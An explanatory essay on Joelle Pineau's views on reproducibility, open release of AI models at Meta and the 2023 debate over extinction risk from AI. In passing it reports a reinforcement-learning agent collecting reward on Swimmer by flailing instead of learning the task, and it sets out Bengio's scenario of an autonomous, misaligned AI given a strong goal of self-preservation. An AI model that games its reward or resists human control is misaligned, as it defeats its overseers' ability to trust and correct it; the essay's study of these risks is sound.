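# Joelle Pineau's public views on open science, AI risk and responsible release

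## Reproducibility checks and ingredient lists for AI

Joelle Pineau is a Montreal-based computer scientist who ran Meta's fundamental AI research until May 2025 and is now chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. In much of her public commentary, she argues that people who build AI should publish enough about their work for outsiders to check it. She has applied that view to academic papers, to large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language) and to what the law should require of AI companies.

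Pineau has worked in universities and industry at the same time. *Joelle Pineau*, her profile page at the Quebec AI institute Mila, lists her as a core academic member of Mila and a professor at McGill University, where she co-directs the Reasoning and Learning Lab. She has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon. She joined Meta, then called Facebook, in May 2017, according to her farewell post in Silicon UK's *Meta AI Head Announces Departure*. That September, Facebook (2017) announced a Montreal branch of Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now short for Fundamental AI Research) under her leadership. Hemmadi (2025), in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, reported that she took charge of the whole laboratory in March 2023 and set 30 May 2025 as her last day. Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, reported her move to Cohere on 14 August 2025, and The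 Decoder's *Cohere raises $500 million in new funding* added that she would continue at McGill and Mila.

On the podcast Pioneers of AI, after her move to Cohere, Pineau distinguished "open source" from "open weights", terms that people often use interchangeably. She used "open source" to mean the academic habit of sharing everything that went into a piece of research, including the code and the data, so that other people can reproduce the result. "Open weights" is narrower. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model locally, fine-tune it and adapt it. But the developer may keep back the training data, and may publish the code for running the model without the code for training it.

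By that standard, most "open" models are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, so a full release is possible, though unusual.

### One algorithm, two results

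The case for publishing more than a finished result is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, one of Pineau's research fields. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more of them. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Researchers typically report a learning curve, which plots reward against training time, and claim progress when a new method's curve is higher than an old one's.

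In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam, Pineau and three colleagues examined how far such comparisons could be trusted. In their best-known experiment, they trained one algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), ten times on HalfCheetah, a standard test that uses a simulated running body. They changed only the random seed between runs. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it determines things like the network's initial weights. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

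The two averages should have been similar, but the curves separated, and a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p = 0.0016. If a researcher had labelled one group "existing method" and the other "our method", the result would have been a clear, statistically significant gap and quite possibly a publication, even though the difference came only from luck.

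Five runs was normal at the time. Of the seven papers from the field that Henderson and colleagues listed, most reported three to five runs, one reported three to nine, and two reported only the best few runs from a larger set. Reporting only the best runs is worse, because it makes an erratic method look better than a steady one.

The experiment shows that a false gap can appear, but not how often, because it used only a few of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published results on Atari 100k, a benchmark built on video games, and found that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty.

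Results varied with the implementation as well as the seed. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network size, and the average final rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. In a supplementary comparison they ran two of the three with a larger batch size, so part of the gap may not come from the code itself. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the test. The algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against about 1,255 for TRPO, while on Hopper, a less stable simulated body, TRPO averaged 2,965 against DDPG's 1,632. An author who reported only one of these tests could present either algorithm as the better one. A program can also score well without learning the task. On Swimmer, it can collect a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing.

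Henderson and colleagues recommended many runs with different seeds, significance tests, and full publication of code, evaluation methods and hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training starts. They suggested using a power analysis to judge whether there were enough runs, rather than naming a correct number. In this analysis, researchers artificially raise one set of results by 25 percent, resample the data many times, and see how often a test detects the improvement. If it seldom does, the experiment needs more runs. The following year, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) also addressed how many runs an experiment needs.

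Even when the code is published, a result can still depend on a lucky seed. Someone who reruns the code with that seed may get the same lucky curve and so, in a narrow sense, reproduce the result. The benefit of published code is that a second team can easily try seeds that the first team did not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling an experiment reproducible when others can trace it, its authors have measured the variance, and its conclusion does not depend on one hidden seed. It still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence", nine years after the HalfCheetah experiment.

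### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading conference in machine learning, went beyond non-binding advice and put questions about reproducibility to every author who wanted to appear there. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the conference's reproducibility programme, which consisted of a checklist, a policy on code, and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers.

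Authors had to complete the checklist both at submission and for the final version, answering yes, no or not applicable to each item. Several items correspond closely to the trouble with HalfCheetah: the exact number of evaluation runs, the range of hyperparameters and the method for choosing among them, error bars, and the computing equipment. In 87 percent of submissions, authors said that they had clearly defined their measures and statistics, yet in 36 percent they marked error bars as not applicable. Only 9 percent of submissions gave theory as their primary subject, so papers without experiments can explain only part of the 36 percent.

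The code policy was less strict. It expected but did not require code from accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and only by the deadline for the final version. Authors could submit a rewritten version of the code they had run, or code that would not run as it stood if it depended on private data or special hardware. Code accompanied 40 percent of papers at submission and 74.4 percent at the final version, compared with less than half at NeurIPS a year earlier. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. In 3,881 cases without code, they wished they had it.

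For the challenge, volunteers picked an accepted paper, tried to obtain its results independently and posted a report. They claimed 173 of the roughly 1,420 papers accepted that year, or about one in eight, which was 92 percent more papers than in the previous challenge at another conference. The volunteers came from 73 institutions, and many were students doing a final course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the reports, and a journal published a small selection. The organisers did not compute an overall success rate because they found that a single score did not suit most of the studies.

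These figures are good evidence that authors will share code without compulsion and that reviewers will open it. They cannot show that papers became more reliable, because every author filled in the checklist, which left no comparison group. The rise in code sharing also lacks a comparison group, and it may have been part of a wider trend, since ICML, another large conference, reached 67 percent in the same year under its own policy. Pineau and colleagues also found that papers with code got higher review scores, and that reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores. Careful authors probably write better papers and fill in forms better, which would produce both patterns even if the checklist had no effect. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on quality, and they list the accuracy of authors' answers among the open questions.

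The organisers could have tested the checklist better in 2019 by giving it to a random half of authors and comparing how well the results in the two sets of papers could be reproduced. The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014, when it sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers and found that one group rejected 57 percent of the papers the other accepted.

Pineau and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from medicine, a review which found that CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, made published reports more complete. That is encouraging for a checklist meant mainly to get details reported, though fuller reporting does not make a weak experiment stronger. The Atari findings of 2021 are less encouraging, because disputed gains were still in circulation two years after NeurIPS began asking every author about error bars. Some of the papers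 may predate the checklist, however. ICML and EMNLP, a language-processing conference, adapted the checklist in 2020 without waiting for proof that it worked, and the reproducibility challenge grew to cover seven conferences.

Pineau and colleagues discuss a study by Edward Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5 percent. The rate was 85 percent when the original authors helped and 4 percent when they did not reply. Authors who trust their results may be quicker to answer, so the gap may overstate the value of help. Still, it suggests that many failures come from missing instructions rather than false findings, and a checklist and a code policy can plausibly fix missing instructions.

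### A food label for AI

In September 2024 Pineau proposed something similar for commercial AI. In a Canadian Press interview published by CP24, *AI companies could be more transparent to help users make informed choices*, she compared AI products with groceries, whose ingredient lists let shoppers decide for themselves whether to eat something. She complained that AI has "a rather paternalistic approach", in which somebody else decides what everyone should or should not do. She suggested that legislation could instead require developers to document the information used to build a model, its capabilities and perhaps some results of their risk assessments. She said she did not yet have a very prescriptive view of what the documents should contain.

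Pineau expected transparency to build trust and to give companies a reason to do their work well, since they would know outsiders would examine it. She also expected transparent companies to discover their mistakes quickly, often before the mistakes reached a product. She had in mind readers at governments, companies and startups that have to answer for how they use AI, and did not expect ordinary users to read the documents closely.

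Pineau's comparison with food labels is a good one, but she draws too much from it. Ingredient labels work alongside food-safety law, which limits what food may contain, and shoppers rely on that law for protection from dangers they cannot judge from a list. Shoppers can also decline a product after reading its label. CP24 pointed out that Meta had added an AI assistant to Facebook and Instagram and did not let users opt out of it. A label on that assistant would have informed users without giving them the choice that shoppers have.

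The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough version of the label. Run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, it scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a flagship model, from training data to risk evaluation to effects on society. Meta did well compared with its best-known rivals in the May 2024 edition, which CP24 quoted, but its standing had changed by the newest edition, from December 2025. The table takes the 2024 scores from CP24 and the later ones from the point changes reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The later models come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

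| Company | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2: 60 | Llama 4: 31 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3: 51 | Claude 4: 46 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 49 | o3: 35 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 47 | Gemini 2.5: 41 |

In 2024 Meta scored only just above the average of 58 for the fourteen companies in that edition. By the end of 2025, six months after Pineau left, it was below the average, which had fallen to about 41. Among the six companies included in all three editions, Meta dropped from first to last.

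The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. These changes explain some of the general decline, but they do not easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5, or why IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history. A lack of contact with the researchers does not explain Meta's drop, since Meta submitted its own report. One concrete reason, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is that Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

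Meta still released the weights of Llama 4, which illustrates the difference between open weights and open source. The five open-weight developers in the 2025 index score higher on average than the eight closed ones, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, average about 81. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average about 30, while the published scores imply an average of about 35 for the closed companies. So a company can release its model's weights and still disclose less about the model than a typical competitor that sells access.

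### Checkable, accountable, safer

Arguments for openness, including Pineau's, tend not to distinguish between the claims that openness makes results checkable, companies accountable, and AI systems safer. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence so far is much better for some than for others.

Pineau has a strong case that openness helps people check results. Henderson and colleagues could compare three versions of one algorithm only because other people had published their code, so the work that exposed the problem depended on openness. But checking results requires full openness, not just published weights. Outsiders can use weights to test how a finished model behaves, but not to repeat the training or find out whether the test questions were in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with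 its tests, and that companies often describe their evaluations in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. In 2020, Pineau and colleagues answered the objection that some experiments are too large to reproduce by pointing out that others had reproduced the game-playing system AlphaGo and the language model BERT within months. That answer is of little use when the developer does not publish how it built the system.

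The evidence on accountability is mixed. When the index's researchers asked companies directly for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent a year later, and Meta's score halved with no penalty. This is an argument for the part of Pineau's proposal that involves legislation, since companies can stop disclosing voluntarily whenever they want. But disclosure alone only gives outsiders grounds for a complaint, and somebody still needs the power to act on it.

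Pineau also claims that openness makes AI safer, but nothing in this material tests that claim. In 2024 she said that transparency exposes mistakes sooner, and on Pioneers of AI she defended "open sourcing early and often" on the ground that developers discover many harmful uses only after releasing a system at scale. This is plausible, and openness does help expose errors in research papers. But neither the NeurIPS programme nor the transparency index measures harms. The programme measured code sharing and reviewers' opinions, and the index measures whether a company reports its risk evaluations, which it could do in full for a dangerous model. Unlike an author correcting a paper, a developer who releases weights also cannot recall the model from people who have already downloaded it.

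## Releasing and withholding models at Meta, 2022 to 2024

Meta had to consider that problem in May 2022, when it offered researchers OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Pineau was then a managing director of Meta AI, and Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists her among the project's advisers on responsible AI. The team deliberately matched the model's size to that of GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a service without sharing its weights or code.

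### OPT-175B, open on application

Meta shared much more than the weights. It published the code for training and running the model, and a logbook of more than 100 pages in which the team recorded every bug, crash and reboot from October 2021 to January 2022. The accompanying paper, *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), also described the public datasets used to train the model and the changes the team made to its settings partway through training, which earlier papers had generally left out. This was close to what Pineau later meant by "open source", except that Meta restricted who could have the model and what they could do with it.

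At launch, anyone could download the smaller versions, with up to 30 billion parameters, but only approved applicants got the full model, and the licence barred commercial use. By late July, Meta (2022) had received more than 4,500 requests and approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. The requests came from individuals as well as institutions, and Meta was still letting people in gradually, so these figures can't be used to calculate a rejection rate. Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan.

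Pineau supported the release mainly because it opened the model to scrutiny. In an MIT Technology Review article that Martin reposted on a forum of the trade association CompTIA, she said that letting others examine one's work is "an important part of research". She added that many of her colleagues had come from universities and knew how far academics lagged behind industry in building such models. In WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns*, published that summer, she complained that other developers kept announcing models with "very little transparency". Zhang and colleagues also argued for the release on environmental grounds, because laboratories that share one trained model avoid the emissions of training their own.

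According to Slator, Pineau had many conversations about how to handle the release, and she acknowledged that it carried "a non-zero risk in terms of harm" as well as a risk to Meta's reputation. But she said that refusing to release a model just because it might be dangerous was "not a research mindset".

"Non-zero" understates what Meta already knew. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 10,000 prompts, had it continue each one 25 times, and found it more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. On one test of stereotypes it scored 69.5 against GPT-3's 67.2, where a higher score means more bias, though the two scored about the same on a second test. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated social media posts in the training data explained much of this. They left out known methods for reducing toxicity because they wanted a replica of GPT-3. Pineau told MIT Technology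 Review that the team had aimed to match GPT-3's toxicity too, so that researchers would have a similar model to study.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the model would generate harmful content, both on its own and through applications researchers built on it. Slator also reported Pineau's view that people around the world disagree about what speech is appropriate, so "You need many voices in that discussion". This addresses only part of the objection. Disagreement about offensive speech is a good reason to consult widely, but hardly anyone defends fraud or harassment, and consultation does not stop an application built on the model from helping with them. The licence and the application form did more to address Mitchell's concern than Pineau's argument did.

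Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-source research group EleutherAI, had the opposite complaint. In IEEE Spectrum's report, excerpted in BINUS University's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, he praised the logbook but said that offering the model only on request, for noncommercial use, "falls short of truly open". Zhang and colleagues defended the restriction, arguing that researchers should measure the model's limitations before companies deployed it widely. *GPT-Free* quotes Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that few research labs had the equipment to run the model at all. Pineau had told IEEE Spectrum that researchers could build on it with "a relatively modest compute budget". That budget was modest compared with the 992 high-end processors Meta used for training, but Meta's own code still needed 16 processors of an older type.

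Pineau expected outsiders both to build on OPT-175B and to "pull it apart" to find its flaws. Meta's July update lists eleven kinds of work that applicants had in mind, including protein design, translation and proofs of theorems, and none is plainly a study of the model's own faults. This suggests that free access attracts people who want to build on a model at least as readily as people who want to examine it. But Meta picked the examples, and they were plans rather than results, so the list does not show that nobody examined the model.

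### Galactica's three days

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. It put a public demo online, as it had that summer with its chatbot BlenderBot 3. Meta had defended BlenderBot 3 despite its occasional anti-Semitic replies (Meyer, 2022, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*). It withdrew the Galactica demo after three days, when users complained that the model produced plausible but false scientific text, some of it offensive. Researchers could still request the models, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

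A year later, Pineau defended Galactica to VentureBeat (2023) as "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release. She said people had suddenly treated it as a product that would write their papers. She also said it produced made-up content less often than other models because it was trained on scientific literature. According to Pineau, Meta withdrew the demo so that nobody would be misled into using it. She conceded that Meta had "probably misjudged" expectations and had not provided a guide to responsible use, and said that today "we would just manage the release".

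But Meta had encouraged users to expect a product by advertising that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. A member of the eight-person team, whom Willison (2023) quoted, said the team was overstretched and released the demo "without checks", even though it knew what the criticisms might be. Better handling of expectations would not have fixed the team's workload or the lack of checks.

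Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the founder of FAIR, blamed the critics, posting sarcastically that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". Pineau, at least in hindsight, accepted some of the blame on Meta's behalf.

Meta controlled the service, so it could easily withdraw the demo for everyone at once, but it could not disable copies of the weights on other people's machines.

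### The LLaMA leak

Meta also required an application for LLaMA, a language model released on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was committed to an "open model of research" (Fortune, 2023). LeCun said researchers had to fill in a form because, after Galactica, people "threw vitriol at our face". His answer suggests that the form was meant to protect Meta's reputation at least as much as the public.

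On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked copy with the official one for The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and confirmed that they matched. Pineau said in a statement that the model was "not accessible to all" and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", although they had in fact succeeded. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta said it would continue with open research.

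The leak exposed a weakness in any gated release of weights. The developer chooses who receives the files, but each recipient can copy them and pass them on. One careless or disobedient recipient is enough to cause a leak, and every approval raises the chance of having one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 668 entities approved for OPT-175B had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^668, or about 49 percent. With a one-in-a-hundred chance each, a leak would be nearly certain. Once a copy is public, the developer cannot revoke it, correct it or see who is using it. Gating therefore delays public access at best, and a developer unwilling to publish a model's weights should hesitate to send them to hundreds of approved strangers.

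LLaMA was also much easier to run than OPT-175B. Meta said that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, and it ran on a single processor that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. OPT-175B's size had been a second barrier to access, after the application form, and the smaller LLaMA models largely removed it. Using them still required technical skill because Meta had not tuned them for conversation.

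Researchers disagreed about how much harm the leak would do. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who were sceptical of such warnings, wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, apparently without a documented case. The Verge published both comments within a week of the leak, much too early to tell who was right. A lack of documented cases is also weak reassurance when the developer cannot observe what people do with their copies. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, worried that leaks would damage trust between companies and academics and make future releases harder.

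In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. In the letter (US Senate, 2023), they asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was updating its policies. Hawley's office reported in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that the senators thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, and ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* quotes them describing the release as "unrestrained and permissive".

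The senators' criticism was a little harsh, since the release had an approval process, but they were right about the consequence. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their warning that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". VentureBeat reported that some experts saw the senators' letter as a threat to open-source AI, and that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. His response did not explain how Meta had assessed the risk.

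### Llama 2 and Meta's own interest

Six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 free of charge and allowed commercial use. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues had called the technology "premature for commercial deployment", so Meta's position had changed considerably in fourteen months. Pineau told VentureBeat that the lessons of Galactica had gone into the next generation of models, and mentioned the guide to responsible use. Such a guide may well help conscientious developers, but it does nothing to prevent deliberate misuse.

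*Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough* (Robison, 2023) describes two restrictions in the licence. Any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and nobody could use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model. The first condition counted users in the month before the release, so it applied to companies that were already that large, but not to a startup that might grow to that size later. Both conditions protect Meta from competitors rather than reduce misuse, and the second also limits the research that Pineau wanted outsiders to do.

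These restrictions fed a dispute over whether Llama 2 was "open source", as Meta called it. Robison noted that, for open-source experts, any limit on how people may use software breaks the definition. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed that the release was not fully open source but thought it far more open than other leading language models of the previous few years. The Open Source Initiative's current definition for AI also requires the data recipe, so removing the restrictions would not have been enough to meet it. The critics have the better case, and Pineau's later distinction between open source and open weights supports them. In April 2024 she was already describing Llama as "open" in the narrower sense that Meta shared the weights.

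Meta openly acknowledged its commercial motive. Nick Clegg, then its president of global public policy, told NPR, "We're not a charity," in an interview carried by WFAE (2023). He expected outsiders to produce innovations that Meta could build into its products. The market analyst Andrew Cornwall told Robison that Meta wanted to become the default provider, and that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price.

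Pineau told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that she would not be at Meta without its commitment to open science, according to Slator, though she acknowledged to IEEE Spectrum that many groups inside the company were interested in using OPT-175B commercially. By 2024 she was speaking openly about the benefits to Meta of releasing models. She hoped to bring outsiders' improvements into later versions of Llama, and cited the community that Meta had built around PyTorch, its widely used machine learning library.

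Meta had a business reason to publish Llama 2 whether or not openness made AI safer, so its behaviour is weak evidence for Pineau's argument. The commercial motive does not make the argument wrong, because a company can profit from a release that also helps researchers.

In April 2024, at an event recorded by the Washington AI Network (2024), Pineau said that outside teams had built about 19,000 derivative models from Llama 2. She also gave a broader reason for openness than she had in 2022, saying that AI was at an early stage and that many people with different points of view should help build it and decide its future.

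The 19,000 models show that there was plenty of demand, but they are little evidence of safety. Pineau went on to say that Meta did not have the capacity to follow up with everyone, and that its way of tracking their innovations was "a little bit ad hoc". She has argued that developers discover many harmful uses only after release, but a developer can learn only from the uses it hears about. Two years after Mitchell warned about downstream applications, Meta could not keep up with most of them.

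### Voicebox and the unwritten rule

In June 2023, between the LLaMA leak and the release of Llama 2, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator that worked in six languages and could reproduce human voices. Meta shared audio samples but withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (quoted in eeNews Europe). The Independent noted that Meta did not name specific harms, though others had warned of scam calls and fake news videos. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta's researchers wanted to balance openness with responsibility, and that Microsoft had withheld its own voice model, VALL-E, over similar concerns.

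Meta gave these reasons, not Pineau personally, but she was running its fundamental AI research at the time, and they are hard to reconcile with what she said about OPT-175B. Meta withheld Voicebox because people might misuse it, which sounds much like the attitude she had called "not a research mindset". Her arguments for release also applied to Voicebox, since outside researchers could have looked for its flaws or used it to develop ways of detecting fake speech.

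The most charitable reading is that Pineau was rejecting only the idea that any possible danger should block a release. That standard would block every capable model, since each could do some harm. Meta's decisions then suggest that it roughly followed a rule of releasing models by default, limiting access while a model's weaknesses are poorly understood, and withholding a model that makes it easy to do serious harm that people cannot already do with public tools. OPT-175B was roughly as capable as a model that people could already pay to use, and a fraudster would still have had to do some work to exploit its text. A voice generator would leave a fraudster much less to do, and its nearest counterpart at Microsoft was not public either.

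This rule is an inference from what Meta did, and it sets no limit on acceptable harm. "Non-zero" could describe anything from an offensive chatbot to a catastrophe. A developer can close a demo but cannot recall published weights, and the rule does not establish whether publishing weights should therefore require stronger evidence of safety. Meta restricted access to LLaMA in February 2023 and offered its successor to businesses in July. It may have concluded that the risk was small, that the leak had made restrictions pointless, or that the commercial opportunity was worth the risk. Each of these reasons would imply a different decision about the next model.

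In Washington, Pineau explained why Meta should have an open approach "right now", and said in the same conversation that the models of 2024 were "nothing compared to" those that would exist in five years. Her case for openness may therefore weaken as models become more capable, but she did not say there which capability would change her mind.

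## The 2023 argument against the focus on extinction risk

In June 2023, Pineau bluntly answered people who feared what much more capable models might do. In March, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others had signed it.

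On 13 June, when Meta showed its latest research to journalists in Paris, Pineau called the conversation about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) "unhinged". According to Heikkilä's MIT Technology Review article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), Pineau thought the extreme focus on future risks left little attention for the harms AI was already causing.

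Others in Canadian AI had made the same complaint. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, where Pineau now works, said in April 2023 that he was nervous that real concerns would "get washed out" by ones drawn from science fiction (Snyder, 2023, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*). Pineau also explained why this would happen.

### Infinite costs and finite ones

Pineau started from the usual way of comparing risks, multiplying the probability of each outcome by the harm it would cause. She said people worried about extinction have "essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome". Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so extinction outweighs any finite harm, however certain or widespread. She said this "takes the oxygen out of the room", leaving harms such as bias, false information and fraud undiscussed.

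The arithmetic is right, but treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to choose between two ways of reducing the risk, a problem Pineau did not mention. Suppose a safety measure cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Either probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the measure would appear to achieve nothing.

Extinction can again be compared with present harms if it is treated as a finite harm. For example, AI might be certain to harm 10,000 people and also have a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. For simplicity, each present harm counts here as one death, which favours the present harm. The expected harm is then 10,000 deaths from the present harm and 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, from extinction, which is 800 times larger. Extinction has the larger expected harm as long as its probability is above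 10,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 800,000.

These inputs are illustrative, and changing them changes the threshold. If the present harm is a tenth as bad as death, the threshold drops to 1 in 8 million. If it affects 8 million people and is as bad as death, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the threshold.

So part of Pineau's complaint holds even if the harm from extinction is treated as finite. Nobody can measure a probability as small as 1 in 800,000 for an event with no precedent. Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can calculate any probability of extinction from AI. Someone who believes only that the probability is not negligible will still rank extinction near the top of almost any list of risks ordered by expected harm.

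But priorities should also depend on how much of the expected harm a given effort would remove. Suppose a budget could halve the present harm in the example, sparing 5,000 people. To do as much good by preventing extinction, the same budget would have to reduce the 0.1 percent risk by one part in 1,600. It may well do so, but the reduction would be very hard to detect, whereas people working on fraud or bias can often count cases before and after. This is a better argument for working on present harms than the one Pineau gave, and it does not depend on how bad anyone else thinks extinction would be.

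### Bengio's calculation

In the remarks that Heikkilä published, Pineau did not name anyone who assumes an infinite cost. At least one of her most prominent opponents does not. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun, set out his reasoning soon after the May statement. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change:

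- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

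The risk of catastrophe is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle factor is the chance that B or C happens, if the two are independent. Bengio suggests averaging the result over many experts' estimates. With made-up values of 50 percent for A, 10 percent each for B and C, and 99 percent for D, the risk is about 0.1 percent. If D is 90 percent, the risk is about 1 percent, so a modest loss of confidence in existing defences makes it ten times larger. Bengio's "catastrophe" also covers severe damage to democracy and human rights, so the result is not a probability of extinction. But every term in the formula is finite and open to argument.

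Bengio does say that even a small probability deserves attention because the harm could be so large. Pineau objected to similar reasoning in which the harm is infinite rather than very large. However, many people who worry about extinction do not think the probability is small. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

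These are personal judgements and may be far too high. But someone whose argument relied on extinction being infinitely bad would have no reason to care whether its probability was 10 percent or one in a billion. The real disagreement is about how likely extinction is and what would reduce the risk, and people can discuss both rationally.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of Pineau's other claim, which is about how people behave. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about AI's present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing.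 The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines also distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change relative to the control group, with p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses.

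| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February, p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May, p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May, p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall in perceived impact in May supports Pineau's argument, and it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, though that was not an exact repeat. The June experiment had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Still, five of the six changes were upward, and the only clear change was an increase in concern about present harms. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

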